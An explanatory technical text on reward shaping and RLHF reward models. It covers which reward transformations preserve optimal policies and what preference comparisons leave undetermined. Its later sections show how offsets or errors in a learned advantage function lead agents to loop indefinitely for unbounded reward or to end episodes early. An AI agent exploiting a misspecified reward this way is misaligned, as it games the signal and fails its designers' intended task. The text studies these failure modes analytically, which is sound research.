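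−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The argument requires that the agent can choose its next state, because differences in F could otherwise average out over random transitions.

The original proof covers a designer who knows nothing about the environment, so any state might lead directly to any other. Designers usually know more. For example, someone building a gridworld may not know where the walls are, but does know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that even with this sort of partial knowledge, the potential-based form is the only one guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their main condition is that when a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them.

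Their work also provides a way to check whether an added term is potential-based without finding Φ. The check compares the term's totals over two two-step routes with the same start and end. Potential-based shaping must give both routes the same total, because only the endpoints and the number of steps matter. In the corridor, "left, left" and "right, left" from cell 1 both end in cell 1. The bicycle-style bonus gives them 0 and 3, so it is not potential-based. The potential-based version gives them 0 and 3 − 3 = 0. Passing this check for all such pairs is proof that a term is potential-based only in environments where the states reached by any two moves from the same state can both lead to a common state in one more step.

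### Scaling, constants, redistribution and rescaling

The simplest way to transform the reward itself is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the returns doesn't change and the optimal policies stay optimal. Multiplying by zero would make all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse their order.

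**Adding a constant** k to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged when all episodes have the same length T, because every policy's return gains the same amount, k(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). The same is true in a discounted task that never ends, where every return gains k/(1 − γ). When episodes vary in length, however, a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short ones. Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor, for example, produces the reward of +1 per step that makes the agent avoid the goal.

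Potential-based shaping explains what goes wrong when a designer adds a constant k to every step. For γ below 1, this constant is the shaping term of the potential Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every nonterminal state. But Φ must be zero at the end of the episode, so proper shaping must add k/(1 − γ) on the final step, instead of k. This amount is the discounted total of receiving k on every step forever, and the designer who adds only k leaves out the rest of it.

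Bonuses that vary from step to step can have the same effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed endings. One-time bonuses for reaching a milestone don't accumulate, but they can still change which route is best.

**Redistribution over successor states** matters only when an action has several possible outcomes. The expected return depends on the average reward for an action, so a designer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another as long as the average stays the same. For example, an action that yields a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability has the same expected reward as one that always yields 0.5. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. If the reward is later used in an environment with different transition probabilities,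 the averages may change, and so may the optimal policy.

Redistribution and shaping can also be combined. Replacing γΦ(s′) with its average gives r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where r(s, a) is the average reward for the action. A network that takes only a state and an action as input can represent this function even when the next state is random.

**Monotone rescaling** changes the values of rewards but keeps their order. It can change the optimal policy because the order of individual rewards doesn't determine the order of their totals. Suppose one path earns 3 and then 0, while another earns 2 and then 2. Without discounting, the second path is better, by 4 to 3. Squaring every reward keeps the rewards in the same order but makes the first path better, by 9 to 8.

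Monotone rescaling can also change the optimal choice within a single step when outcomes are random. An even chance of 3 or 0 is worth 1.5 on average, less than a certain 2. Squaring the rewards makes the gamble worth 4.5 and the safe option 4, so the gamble becomes the better choice. Monotone rescaling is harmless only in special cases, such as a single choice between certain outcomes. Correctly ordered scores are therefore not enough for an agent that adds or averages them.

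### All the changes that keep the optimal policy

If a designer knows the environment's transition probabilities and which actions are optimal, many more changes are possible. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them. Let r be the original reward and r′ the new one. The two have the same set of optimal policies exactly when there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

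E[r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality if a is an optimal action under r, and strict inequality if it isn't.

Ψ(s) is the highest expected return from state s under the new reward. The left-hand side is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The condition therefore requires the originally optimal actions to reach the new maximum and all other actions to fall short of it, by any amount.

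The left-hand side never exceeds Ψ(s), and it equals Ψ(s) for at least one action because every state has an optimal action under r. Ψ(s) is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over all actions. This is the Bellman optimality equation for r′, which defines the optimal value of a state as the largest achievable sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Ψ must be V* for r′. The actions that achieve equality are therefore the optimal actions under r′, and they are the same as under r.

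The condition also works as a recipe. Choose any Ψ that is zero at terminal states. Give every suboptimal action any positive penalty and every optimal action a penalty of zero, and then set

r′(s, a, s′) = Ψ(s) − γΨ(s′) − penalty(s, a)

The first two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −Ψ. So, apart from redistribution, every reward with the right optimal policies consists of a shaping term and penalties for mistakes. The negative of A* is one of many possible sets of penalties.

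Because the sizes of the penalties are arbitrary, such a change can reorder the suboptimal policies. In the corridor, if Ψ is zero and the penalty for going left is 5 in cell 1 and 0.1 in cell 2, going right is still optimal everywhere. But the change reverses the ranking of two imperfect agents that start in cell 1. The first goes left half the time in cell 1 and always goes right in cell 2, so it wastes one step on average. The second goes left half the time in cell 2 only, and wastes two. Their expected returns are −3 and −4 under the true reward, but −5 and −0.1 under the new one.

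Training often stops short of an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve this ranking, but arbitrarily chosen penalties do not.

### Agents that keep some randomness

Many algorithms don't look for a strictly optimal policy. They add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, so that the agent continues to try different actions. The agent then maximizes reward plus α times entropy, where α is a positive weight. Its policy chooses actions with probabilities

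π(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ_soft(s, a))

where β = 1/α and Q_soft is a version of the action value that includes the future entropy bonuses. The weight α acts like a temperature: at a high temperature the choices are nearly random, and at a low one the agent nearly always takes the best action.

Potential-based shaping still leaves the entropy-regularized policy unchanged. It subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the Q_soft of every action in a state, which doesn't affect the action probabilities. Redistribution also leaves the policy unchanged, because it doesn't change Q_soft. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same entropy-regularized policy exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution, or both.

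Positive scaling therefore now changes the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by c while keeping α fixed has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by c. For example, if an agent at α = 1 makes one last choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1, it takes the better action 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. Scaling also matters when training penalizes an agent for moving away from a reference policy, because larger rewards give the penalty less relative weight. Changing the penalties for suboptimal actions also changes the policy, even if the best action in each state stays the same.

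### Taking the highest score or adding scores up

So far the agent has used the function as a reward and added it up over time. A simpler option is to act greedily, taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The errors that leave the agent's behavior optimal differ between the two uses.

Adding a shift b(s) that depends only on the state doesn't change which actions a greedy agent chooses, because it changes the scores of all actions in that state equally. But an agent that adds up the scores receives b(s) every time it visits s, so the shift acts as a reward for being there. If we add 3 to both A* scores in cell 2 of the corridor, a greedy agent there compares 3 for going right with 1 for going back, so it still goes right and reaches the goal. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without discounting gets 0 for stepping right from cell 1 and 1 for stepping back from cell 2. It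 can increase its total without limit by moving back and forth between the two cells, so it never reaches the goal.

Reinforcement learning can still find the optimal policy under some reward changes that mislead a greedy agent. For example, if the true reward is −1 per move and we add shaping with a potential of 5 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, then going right from cell 1 scores −6 and bumping the wall there scores −1. A greedy agent bumps the wall forever. An agent that looks ahead goes right, because bumping the wall only postpones the −6. Going right twice returns −7 in total, while bumping the wall first returns −8.

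The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) covers both greedy use and optimization over many steps. When the discount factor γ is zero, only the next score counts, as in greedy use, and the term reduces to −Φ(s), which depends only on the state. When γ is above zero, subtracting Φ(s) is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if γΦ(s′) is also added. A reward model that scores the best action highest in every state may therefore still be a bad reward to optimize over many steps, and a good reward may be useless for picking actions directly.

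### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons rarely determine a unique reward. This is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards fit several types of comparison, assuming that raters judge by discounted return. They consider raters who always choose the higher return and raters whose errors follow the logistic formula, which makes errors more likely when the returns are close.

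| What raters compare | Raters' answers | Changes to the reward that the answers can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length | logistic errors | none |
| Whole episodes | logistic errors | shaping with the same Φ at every start state |
| Segments of any length | no errors | positive scaling; in some environments, any monotone rescaling that keeps zero at zero |
| Whole episodes | no errors | positive scaling and shaping with the same Φ at every start state; possibly others |
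| Lotteries over whole episodes | no errors | positive scaling and shaping with the same Φ at every start state |

Comparisons of segments can't determine the rewards of impossible transitions, and comparisons of whole episodes can't determine the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach from a start state. Neither gap affects how well an agent does in the same environment.

The result in the first row looks surprisingly strong because it depends on comparing segments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty segment. The empty segment has a return of zero, so the step's exact reward can be calculated from the odds of choosing the step over it. Real raters don't make that comparison. When all clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the constant can't be detected. Skalse and colleagues leave the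 effect of limits on segment length to future work.

Comparisons between single actions taken in the same state constrain the reward even less, because any shift b(s) cancels. This happens when raters compare two chatbot replies to the same prompt. The shift doesn't affect which reply is best, but it would matter if an agent added up the scores across many states, because the comparisons don't determine b(s).

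By the telescoping proof, shaping lowers an episode's return by Φ(s₀). If Φ is the same at every start state, all returns fall equally, so comparisons of whole episodes can't detect the shaping. Comparing episodes from different start states would reveal any difference in Φ between those states. The undetectable shaping doesn't affect the optimal policy, so noisy comparisons of whole episodes contain enough information to find that policy.

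Even error-free answers can contain too little information to identify the optimal policy. In a deterministic environment, knowing which episode has the highest return is enough, because the agent can produce that episode. In a random environment, the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, as in the earlier gamble with a win of 11 or 9.

When raters make logistic errors, how often they choose one outcome over another reveals the size of the difference in value. If three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 0, a rater chooses the first over the second about 73% of the time and the second over the third about 88% of the time. Squaring the values keeps their order but raises both figures above 98%. Comparisons between lotteries can also reveal the size of the differences, even without errors, because a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome depends on it. The proof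 for lotteries uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, which is based on this reasoning.

Raters' errors are informative only if their frequency depends in a known way on the difference in return between the segments. A rater who picks the wrong segment 10% of the time, however large the difference, reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Both are strong assumptions when the data are a few hundred human answers.

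They also assume that raters judge by return, but the delivery experiments give good reason to doubt this. The general problem is misspecification, where the model of how people produce the data is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in methods that infer a reward from observed behavior. They argue that any realistic model of people will be somewhat misspecified, so it is important to know which errors a method can tolerate.

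When raters judge by regret, their choices depend on the reward only through A*, so their comparisons can reveal at most A*. Skalse and colleagues prove that A* determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Neither transformation changes which policies are optimal, which is consistent with the earlier proof that comparisons by regret identify the optimal policies.

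## What happens when an exact advantage or value function is used as the reward?

If raters choose by regret, the reward model approximates A*. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact A* as its reward still learns optimal behavior, with an exception when delay carries no penalty. Other value-like functions preserve optimal behavior less reliably.

A variant of the corridor shows how they differ. Reaching the goal now gives a reward of 10, moving between cells gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Cell 1 also has a side door that gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. Walking to the goal from cell 1 has a discounted return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better than taking the door. In the table, π is a policy that heads for the door from both cells.

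| Cell and move | r | A* | A_π | Q* | V* of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0 | 0 | −1.52 | 9 | 10 |
| 1, left (wall) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 1, door | 8 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2, right | 10 | 0 | 2.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, left | 0 | −1.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 |

### When the best reward in every state is zero

The proof starts with a more general theorem. Let g be any reward function whose maximum over actions is zero in every state. Then the optimal policies for g are those that take only actions with a reward of zero.

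No reward is above zero, so no return can be above zero either. But every state offers an action with a reward of zero, and an agent that always takes such an action has a return of zero. The optimal value under g is therefore zero in every state. Writing Q_g* and V_g* for the optimal values under g,

Q_g*(s, a) = g(s, a) + γE[V_g*(s′)] = g(s, a) + γ · 0 = g(s, a)

The reward for an action thus equals its optimal action value, so the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best in the long run.

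A* meets the theorem's condition because its highest value in every state is zero. An agent trained on A* therefore learns to take actions whose A* is zero, which are optimal under the true reward r. Knox and colleagues state as a corollary that A* and r have the same set of optimal policies.

The value of γ doesn't matter here because it multiplies zero, so a designer who trains on A* gets the same optimal policies with any discount factor. With the true reward r, changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy. At a discount factor of 0.5, the goal is worth only 5 from cell 1, so an agent trained on r takes the door for 8. An agent trained on A* compares 0 for going right with −1 for the door at any discount factor. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess γ, even with single-step comparisons, because raters who judge by regret have already taken the future into account.

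The optimal policy also no longer depends on the transition rule, which is a drawback. If someone reversed the controls so that "right" moved the agent left, pressing "right" in both cells would still be optimal under the old A*, and an agent trained on it would stay at the wall forever.

The discount factor still affects how imperfect agents rank. Of the two from the original corridor, one goes left half the time in cell 1 and the other does so in cell 2. With A* as the reward and no discounting, their returns from cell 1 are −1 and −2, which is the correct order. With a discount factor of 0.5, the returns are −0.67 and −0.57, so the worse agent scores higher because its mistakes come later and are discounted more.

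### A* as a shaped reward

A* is also what results from potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. The expected shaped reward for an action is

E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

When transitions are random, the shaped reward for a particular transition can differ from A*, but its expected value over successor states is still A*. The potential Φ = V* is also zero at the end of an episode, as required, because V* is zero in an absorbing state.

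At the original discount factor, a policy's expected return under A* is therefore V_π(s) − V*(s), as long as the leftover potential vanishes. This is the policy's total shortfall from optimal, and it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues give a general method for building a reward from a state function Ψ and penalties for suboptimal actions. A* is the reward this method produces when Ψ is zero and each penalty equals the return lost by taking that action. The discount factor γ appears in the method only as a multiplier of Ψ, so a reward built with Ψ = 0 preserves optimal behavior at every γ, while shaping with other potentials depends on the γ used to build the reward.

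Ng, Harada and Russell recommended V* as a potential because shaping with it makes the optimal value function zero everywhere, which is easy to learn. In one of their gridworld experiments, which Klassen describes, the agent moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They approximated V* as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempt should make about 0.8 steps of progress.

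An approximation was necessary because finding V* is most of the work of solving the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this circular, since the designer needs the solution to help the agent find it, and instead uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. In RLHF, the information comes from the raters, who under the regret model already know or sense which decisions are good.

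Once A* is available, reinforcement learning on it is unnecessary, because the agent can act optimally by picking the action with the highest A* in each state. Training a policy to maximize the sum of A* leads to the same behavior, but the agent has to interact with the environment and make mistakes along the way.

### Does the agent learn faster?

Knox and colleagues tested whether using A* as the reward at least speeds up learning. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted highest estimate in the next state.

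The agents learned in 100 random gridworlds of the delivery-game type, from 3 to 15 cells wide and 5 to 10 cells high. Each agent trained for 1,600 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The researchers compared three rewards: the true one, exact A*, and an A* learned from 100,000 comparisons by simulated raters who always chose the segment with less regret. They measured the area between each learning curve and optimal performance, so a smaller area meant faster learning.

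Learning was slowest with the true reward, faster with exact A*, and fastest with the learned A*. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00003).

The experiment's settings help explain why A* did so well. All estimates started at zero, which is already correct for every optimal action when A* is the reward. In a deterministic gridworld, the best estimate in the next state therefore stays at zero. The learning rate was 1, so each update replaced the old estimate completely, and the estimate for a bad action became exactly A* the first time the agent tried it. With the true reward, estimates for cells far from the goal become accurate only after those for nearer cells do.

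Müller and Kudenko (2025) show more generally that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial action values, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit. Starting the action values at zero was favorable for A* but not necessarily for the true reward. Knox and colleagues also tuned the algorithm's settings on ten learned A* functions, so the comparison probably overstates how much better A* performs than the true reward. The tuning may also explain why the learned function did better than the exact one, which is otherwise surprising.

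Shaping can also slow learning. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) trained simulated robots with the soft actor-critic algorithm, using estimated state values as the potential. The algorithm performed worse with the shaping term than with the original reward alone. They attribute this to the changed scale of the rewards, to which such algorithms are sensitive, and to the algorithm still trying to optimize over the full horizon. Their own method also lowers the discount factor, so that the agent relies on the value estimates for the distant future, and this made learning faster. The Q-learning result is good evidence that A* can be an easy reward to learn from, but it doesn't hold for every algorithm.

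### When staying put also scores zero

The corollary has an exception at γ = 1. Suppose the corridor's rewards are still 10 at the goal, 8 at the door and 0 for every other move, but there is no discounting. Waiting no longer reduces the return from reaching the goal, so V* is 10 in both cells. Bumping the wall leaves the agent in a state worth 10, so that action has an A* of zero. Going right and going back left also have an A* of zero, and only taking the door has a lower one, at −2.

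An agent trained on this A* has no incentive to reach the goal, because walking there and wandering forever both give a return of 0. Taking the door gives a lower return than wandering. Under the true reward, the returns are 10 for the goal, 8 for the door, and 0 for wandering.

The general theorem still holds here, because wandering is optimal when A* is the reward. The corollary fails because it also assumes that any policy that takes only actions with the highest A* is optimal for the true reward, which needn't be true without discounting. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) calls an example "pathological" because the optimal action values don't determine an optimal policy.

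In the older terms used in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009), a policy is optimal exactly when it is both "thrifty" and "equalizing." A thrifty policy never takes an action that lowers the value still available, so A* is zero for every action it takes. An equalizing policy eventually collects that value. The wandering agent is thrifty but not equalizing, because it leaves the value available forever.

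The shaping proof fails at the same point. Its leftover term is the potential of the state the agent has reached, which stays at 10 if the agent never finishes. The version Klassen presents rules this out for γ = 1 by assuming every policy eventually reaches the absorbing state. That assumption is false in any task where the agent can stay at a wall.

A negative reward (a cost) on every step is enough to avoid the problem. When γ = 1 and transitions are deterministic, the V* terms cancel around a loop, so the loop's total A* equals its total true reward, which is negative if every step has a cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) notes that researchers usually assume a minimum positive cost per step in these problems, because an agent could otherwise stay in a cost-free region forever without reaching the goal.

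In the gridworlds of Knox and colleagues, an agent can also loop between two neighboring coins without penalty. The tasks are nominally undiscounted, but the researchers used γ = 0.999, mainly so that their calculations would finish. This also makes the advantage of waiting slightly negative wherever V* is positive. For example, staying put in a state with a value of 10 has an A* of only −0.01, which a modest estimation error could erase.

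### The advantage of a policy that isn't optimal

If raters judge actions against the behavior they expect from the agent, and not against optimal behavior, the reward model approximates A_π for some ordinary policy π. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the identity that connects A_π to shaping:

E[r(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)] − V_π(s) = A_π(s, a)

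Using A_π as the reward is therefore equivalent in expectation to shaping r with the potential Φ = V_π. Full reinforcement learning at the same γ keeps the optimal policies, however bad π is, provided that V_π is finite and the leftover potential vanishes. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, π always heads for the door. Going right in cell 1 scores −1.52, because π would then turn around and come back. Going right again in cell 2 scores 2.8, so the discounted total is −1.52 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 1. The door scores 0, so the agent learns to walk to the goal. The difference of 1 equals the difference between the true returns, which are 9 for the goal and 8 for the door.

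The positive scores don't create an incentive to loop at the same γ, because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Acting greedily on A_π gives a weaker result, a policy that is never worse than π but may not be optimal. In cell 1, going right has an advantage of −1.52 and taking the door has an advantage of 0, so the greedy agent takes the door. In cell 2 it goes right, which improves on π. This is one round of policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly computes the current policy's advantages and then acts greedily on them. In the corridor, a second round would make the policy optimal, because cell 2 is now worth 10 and going right from cell 1 has an advantage of 9 − 8 = 1.

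One round of policy improvement may sometimes be nearly enough. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) presents an algorithm that estimates the random policy's action values and improves them with a few steps of lookahead, on the assumption that this is enough to find the optimal action. This assumption holds only in some tasks, so a designer can't count on it.

Training on A_π at a different discount factor removes the guarantee too. Call the new factor γ′. For a single transition, the shaped reward can be split into two parts:

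r + γV_π(s′) − V_π(s) = [r + (γ − γ′)V_π(s′)] + [γ′V_π(s′) − V_π(s)]

The second bracket is ordinary shaping at the new discount factor, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The agent therefore maximizes the first bracket, which is the true reward plus a bonus on every step for entering states from which π does well. If γ′ is above γ, the bonus becomes a penalty. At γ′ = 0.5, walking to the goal in the corridor scores −1.52 + 0.5 × 2.8 = −0.12, so the agent takes the door.

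Cheng and colleagues use the reward in the first bracket in their method, and their small example shows how much the choice of π matters. An agent starts near the left end of a chain of ten states. At γ = 0.9 it should always go right, although one step that way gives a reward of −0.2 and a reward of 0.1 is close by on the left. When they halved the discount factor to 0.45, the best policy under the plain reward became short-sighted. The agent still failed to find the optimal policy when the bonus used the value function of that short-sighted policy, but it succeeded when the bonus used the value function of a policy that moved at random.

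The random policy earned even less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values were more useful because they rose and fell along the chain in the same pattern as V*. At a shorter horizon, the usefulness of V_π depends on whether it is higher in the states that are really better, and a policy with a higher return doesn't necessarily have values that track this more reliably.

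Cheng and colleagues also bound the loss of true return. If adding some constant to V_π brings it within ε of V* in every state, the optimal policy for the modified task loses at most ((1 − γ′)/(1 − γ))²ε. For the chain this is about 30ε, so a small difference from V* can lead to a much larger loss. If V_π equals V*, the loss is zero at every discount factor, which agrees with the corollary.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms successfully use A_π in every update. Schulman and colleagues estimate an action's advantage by summing shaped rewards with a steeper discount, then use the estimate to decide how much more likely to make the action. If V_π is exact, the steeper discount does not bias the estimate, because the later advantages average zero as long as the agent follows π. The algorithm also recomputes the values as the policy changes. However, a reward model that is trained once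 and then frozen still scores actions relative to the old π after the agent's policy has changed.

### Adding up action values or state values

Q*(s, a) equals A*(s, a) plus V*(s), which depends only on the state. Adding V*(s) therefore doesn't change which action a greedy agent chooses, but an agent that maximizes the sum of Q* over time also receives V*(s) every time it visits s.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, walking from cell 1 to the goal earns 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 when Q* is the reward. Bumping the wall earns 8.1 each time, or 8.1/(1 − 0.9) = 81 if repeated forever. Moving back and forth between the two cells forever earns about 85.7. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 only once, but every Q* value already includes the discounted value of reaching it, so the agent can collect that value again on every step as long as it never arrives.

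Even a little lookahead causes this. With any discount factor above about 0.18, an agent next to the goal does better by turning back.

When values are negative, the double counting has the opposite effect and biases the agent toward ending the episode. In the original corridor, with −1 per step and γ = 1, suppose cell 1 has a door that ends the episode with a reward of −2.5. Walking to the goal is better because its total reward is −2. But the Q* scores along that path are −2 and −1, which sum to −3, while the door scores −2.5, so an agent trained on Q* takes the door.

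A designer might instead reward the agent with V* of the state it enters. In the version with the goal worth 10, this fails even for a greedy agent. The goal is an absorbing state with a value of zero, because the agent earns the 10 points on the transition into it. In cell 2, the agent compares 0 for entering the goal with 9 for going back, and turns around. An agent that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards also avoids the goal. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal earns 10, bumping the wall forever earns 90, and moving back and forth forever earns about 95.

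Acting greedily on V* fails here because it leaves out the immediate reward. If all the actions in a state have the same expected reward, ranking them by the expected V* of the next state gives the same order as Q*. This is true in the original corridor, where a greedy agent walks straight to the goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers a similar case, where the reward depends only on the state, and proves that using V* as the reward with a discount factor of zero yields only policies that are optimal for the original task. Some optimal policies may be missing.

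V* can be used as a reward over many steps if a correction term is added. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) constructs a reward for a new discount factor γ′ by taking V*(s) and subtracting γ′ times the highest expected V* of the next state over all actions. The subtraction removes the part of V* that the agent will collect later, so that part isn't counted twice. Under this reward and γ′, the optimal value of each state is still V*, and the optimal policies are unchanged.

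*Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) trains agents on state values learned from observation. It warns that maximizing an incorrect value function directly can leave an agent stuck in a poor region, and proposes the reward γV(s′) − V(s) as an alternative. This is a shaping term without any underlying reward. If V is zero wherever an episode ends, every policy gets the same return from a given start state, so the term doesn't favor any policy. It can guide the agent only if V stays above zero at the goal, because the return then includes the goal's discounted value, which is larger the sooner the agent arrives. Adding the true reward to γV*(s′) − V*(s) gives A*, which can guide the agent even when the value at the goal is zero.

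### Five quantities and three uses

The table assumes that the functions are exact and that either γ is below 1 or every loop has negative total reward. "Safe" means that the set of optimal policies is the same as in the true task. In the last column, the discount factor is above zero but differs from the true task's.

| Quantity | Greedy use | Full learning, same γ | Full learning, another γ |
|---|---|---|---|
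| r | unsafe: ignores later rewards | safe | no guarantee: the agent may become too short-sighted or too patient |
| A* | safe | safe | safe, but may reorder imperfect policies |
| A_π | one round of improvement on π | safe | no guarantee: adds a bonus or penalty based on V_π |
| Q* | safe | unsafe: counts future reward repeatedly | unsafe |
| V* of the next state | safe for choosing actions only if all actions in a state have the same expected reward | unsafe: counts future reward repeatedly | unsafe |

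## How do errors in a learned advantage cause loops, early stopping and other exploits?

An exact A* is safe to use as a reward because its highest value in every state is zero. A network fitted to a limited set of comparisons only approximates this. If its highest score in some states is above zero, the agent can collect positive reward on every visit and may do better by staying than by finishing. If the highest score is below zero, every step gives a negative reward, and the agent may do better by ending the episode early.

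Many such errors shrink as raters supply more comparisons, but a constant added to every score does not.

### An offset that comparisons don't determine

Suppose a network outputs A* + c, where c is the same constant for every move. The constant cancels in comparisons between segments of equal length, so every value of c fits the raters' choices equally well. Knox and colleagues point out that the highest score the network gives any move is therefore arbitrary.

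An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step is unaffected, but one that adds up scores receives an extra c on every step until the episode ends. In the original corridor, c = 1.5 raises the score for going right from 0 to 1.5, for bumping the wall from −1 to 0.5, and for going back from −2 to −0.5.

| Behavior from cell 1 | True return | Sum of A* | Sum of A* + 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
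| Walk to the goal | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Bump the wall 7 times, then walk to the goal | −9 | −7 | 6.5 |
| Bump the wall forever | falls without limit | falls without limit | grows without limit |

Finishing earns 3 in total, while bumping the wall earns 0.5 per step forever. The network still ranks "right" above "left" in both cells and fits the raters' choices perfectly.

With a smaller offset, such as c = 0.5, bumping the wall scores −0.5, so the agent walks to the goal. In general, a loop yields positive total reward when c exceeds the loop's average loss per step. Every loop in the corridor loses 1 per step, so positive offsets below 1 are harmless there. In a delivery-type gridworld, a loop between two neighboring coins loses nothing, so any positive offset gives it positive total reward.

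A negative offset can have the opposite effect, making the agent end the episode early. Suppose a task gives a reward of +1 per step, including the step that ends the episode, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and ending at once has a return of 1, so A* is 0 for staying and −9 for ending. With an offset of c = −2, staying scores −2 on every step, for a discounted total of −20. Ending at once scores −9 − 2 = −11, so the agent stops immediately and gets only a tenth of the available return. In this task, any offset below −1 has this result.

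Negative offsets can also make the agent choose a worse ending in tasks that are supposed to end. In the corridor with a door worth −2.5 in cell 1, the door has an A* of −0.5. With c = −1, the two steps to the goal score −2 in total and the door scores −1.5, so the agent takes the door.

Developers' design choices set the constant c, often unintentionally. If the scores approximate A*, shifting them to average zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, adds the average regret per step to every score. The more mistakes the recorded behavior contains, the larger this positive offset and the stronger the incentive to loop. Other projects limit the range of the network's output or penalize large weights. Knox and colleagues note that the papers using these methods don't discuss the methods' implicit assumptions about people's goals.

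Many projects avoid the consequences by giving all episodes the same length. In their robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced endings, such as the robot falling over, with a penalty that the agent had to learn. In Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent. They did this because endings reveal something about the task, and they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance. The change also made a constant offset harmless.

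### Which errors make an agent loop

Errors that vary between states can also create profitable loops. Knox and colleagues propose a criterion that covers both these errors and the constant offset. Among all segments that start and end in the same state, which they call loops, they look for the one with the highest total learned score. If that total is positive and there is no discounting, an agent trained on the scores never ends the episode, because it can repeat the loop for an unlimited return. If the total is negative, the agent ends the episode, because continuing forever would lead to an unlimited loss.

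Whether this hurts depends on the true task. The table compares training on the scores as rewards to acting greedily on them. Each cell gives the method that should do at least as well as the other.

| Best loop under the learned scores | Optimal behavior ends the episode | Optimal behavior never ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Positive total | greedy use | training on the scores |
| Negative total | training on the scores | greedy use |

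The paper's table lists the two methods the other way around, contradicting its explanation of the criterion. The entries here follow the explanation.

Training an agent on the learned scores can work better than greedily picking the highest-scoring action at each step, because adding up the scores sometimes corrects for a wrong ranking. Suppose a network trained on too few comparisons gives −0.3 to "right" in cell 1, −0.2 to bumping the wall there, and 0 to "right" in cell 2. A greedy agent bumps the wall forever. An agent that maximizes the total score walks to the goal, because walking loses 0.3 while bumping the wall just twice loses 0.4.

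Knox and colleagues tested the criterion in 90 gridworlds of three to ten cells. In 60 of them the optimal policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it collected +1 per step forever. Simulated raters who chose by regret supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of segments one or two steps long, either without errors or with logistic ones, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the criterion predicted the better method in 73 of those. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal and differed by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

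This is strong evidence that a bias for or against ending the episode explains the differences between the methods, but much weaker evidence that such differences are rare, since tiny grids leave little room for mistakes. The criterion is also hard to apply in other environments, because checking every loop requires knowing how the environment works. In a random environment, the designer instead has to find the highest long-run average score of any policy. Knox and colleagues have not worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative after training, so they warn designers not to rely on it.

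### Setting the best score to zero

If the trouble comes from best scores that aren't zero, the designer can make them zero by subtracting each state's highest score from the scores of all its actions. Knox and colleagues tried this in 90 small gridworlds and found no difference between acting greedily on the original scores and training on the shifted ones, as their theorem predicts.

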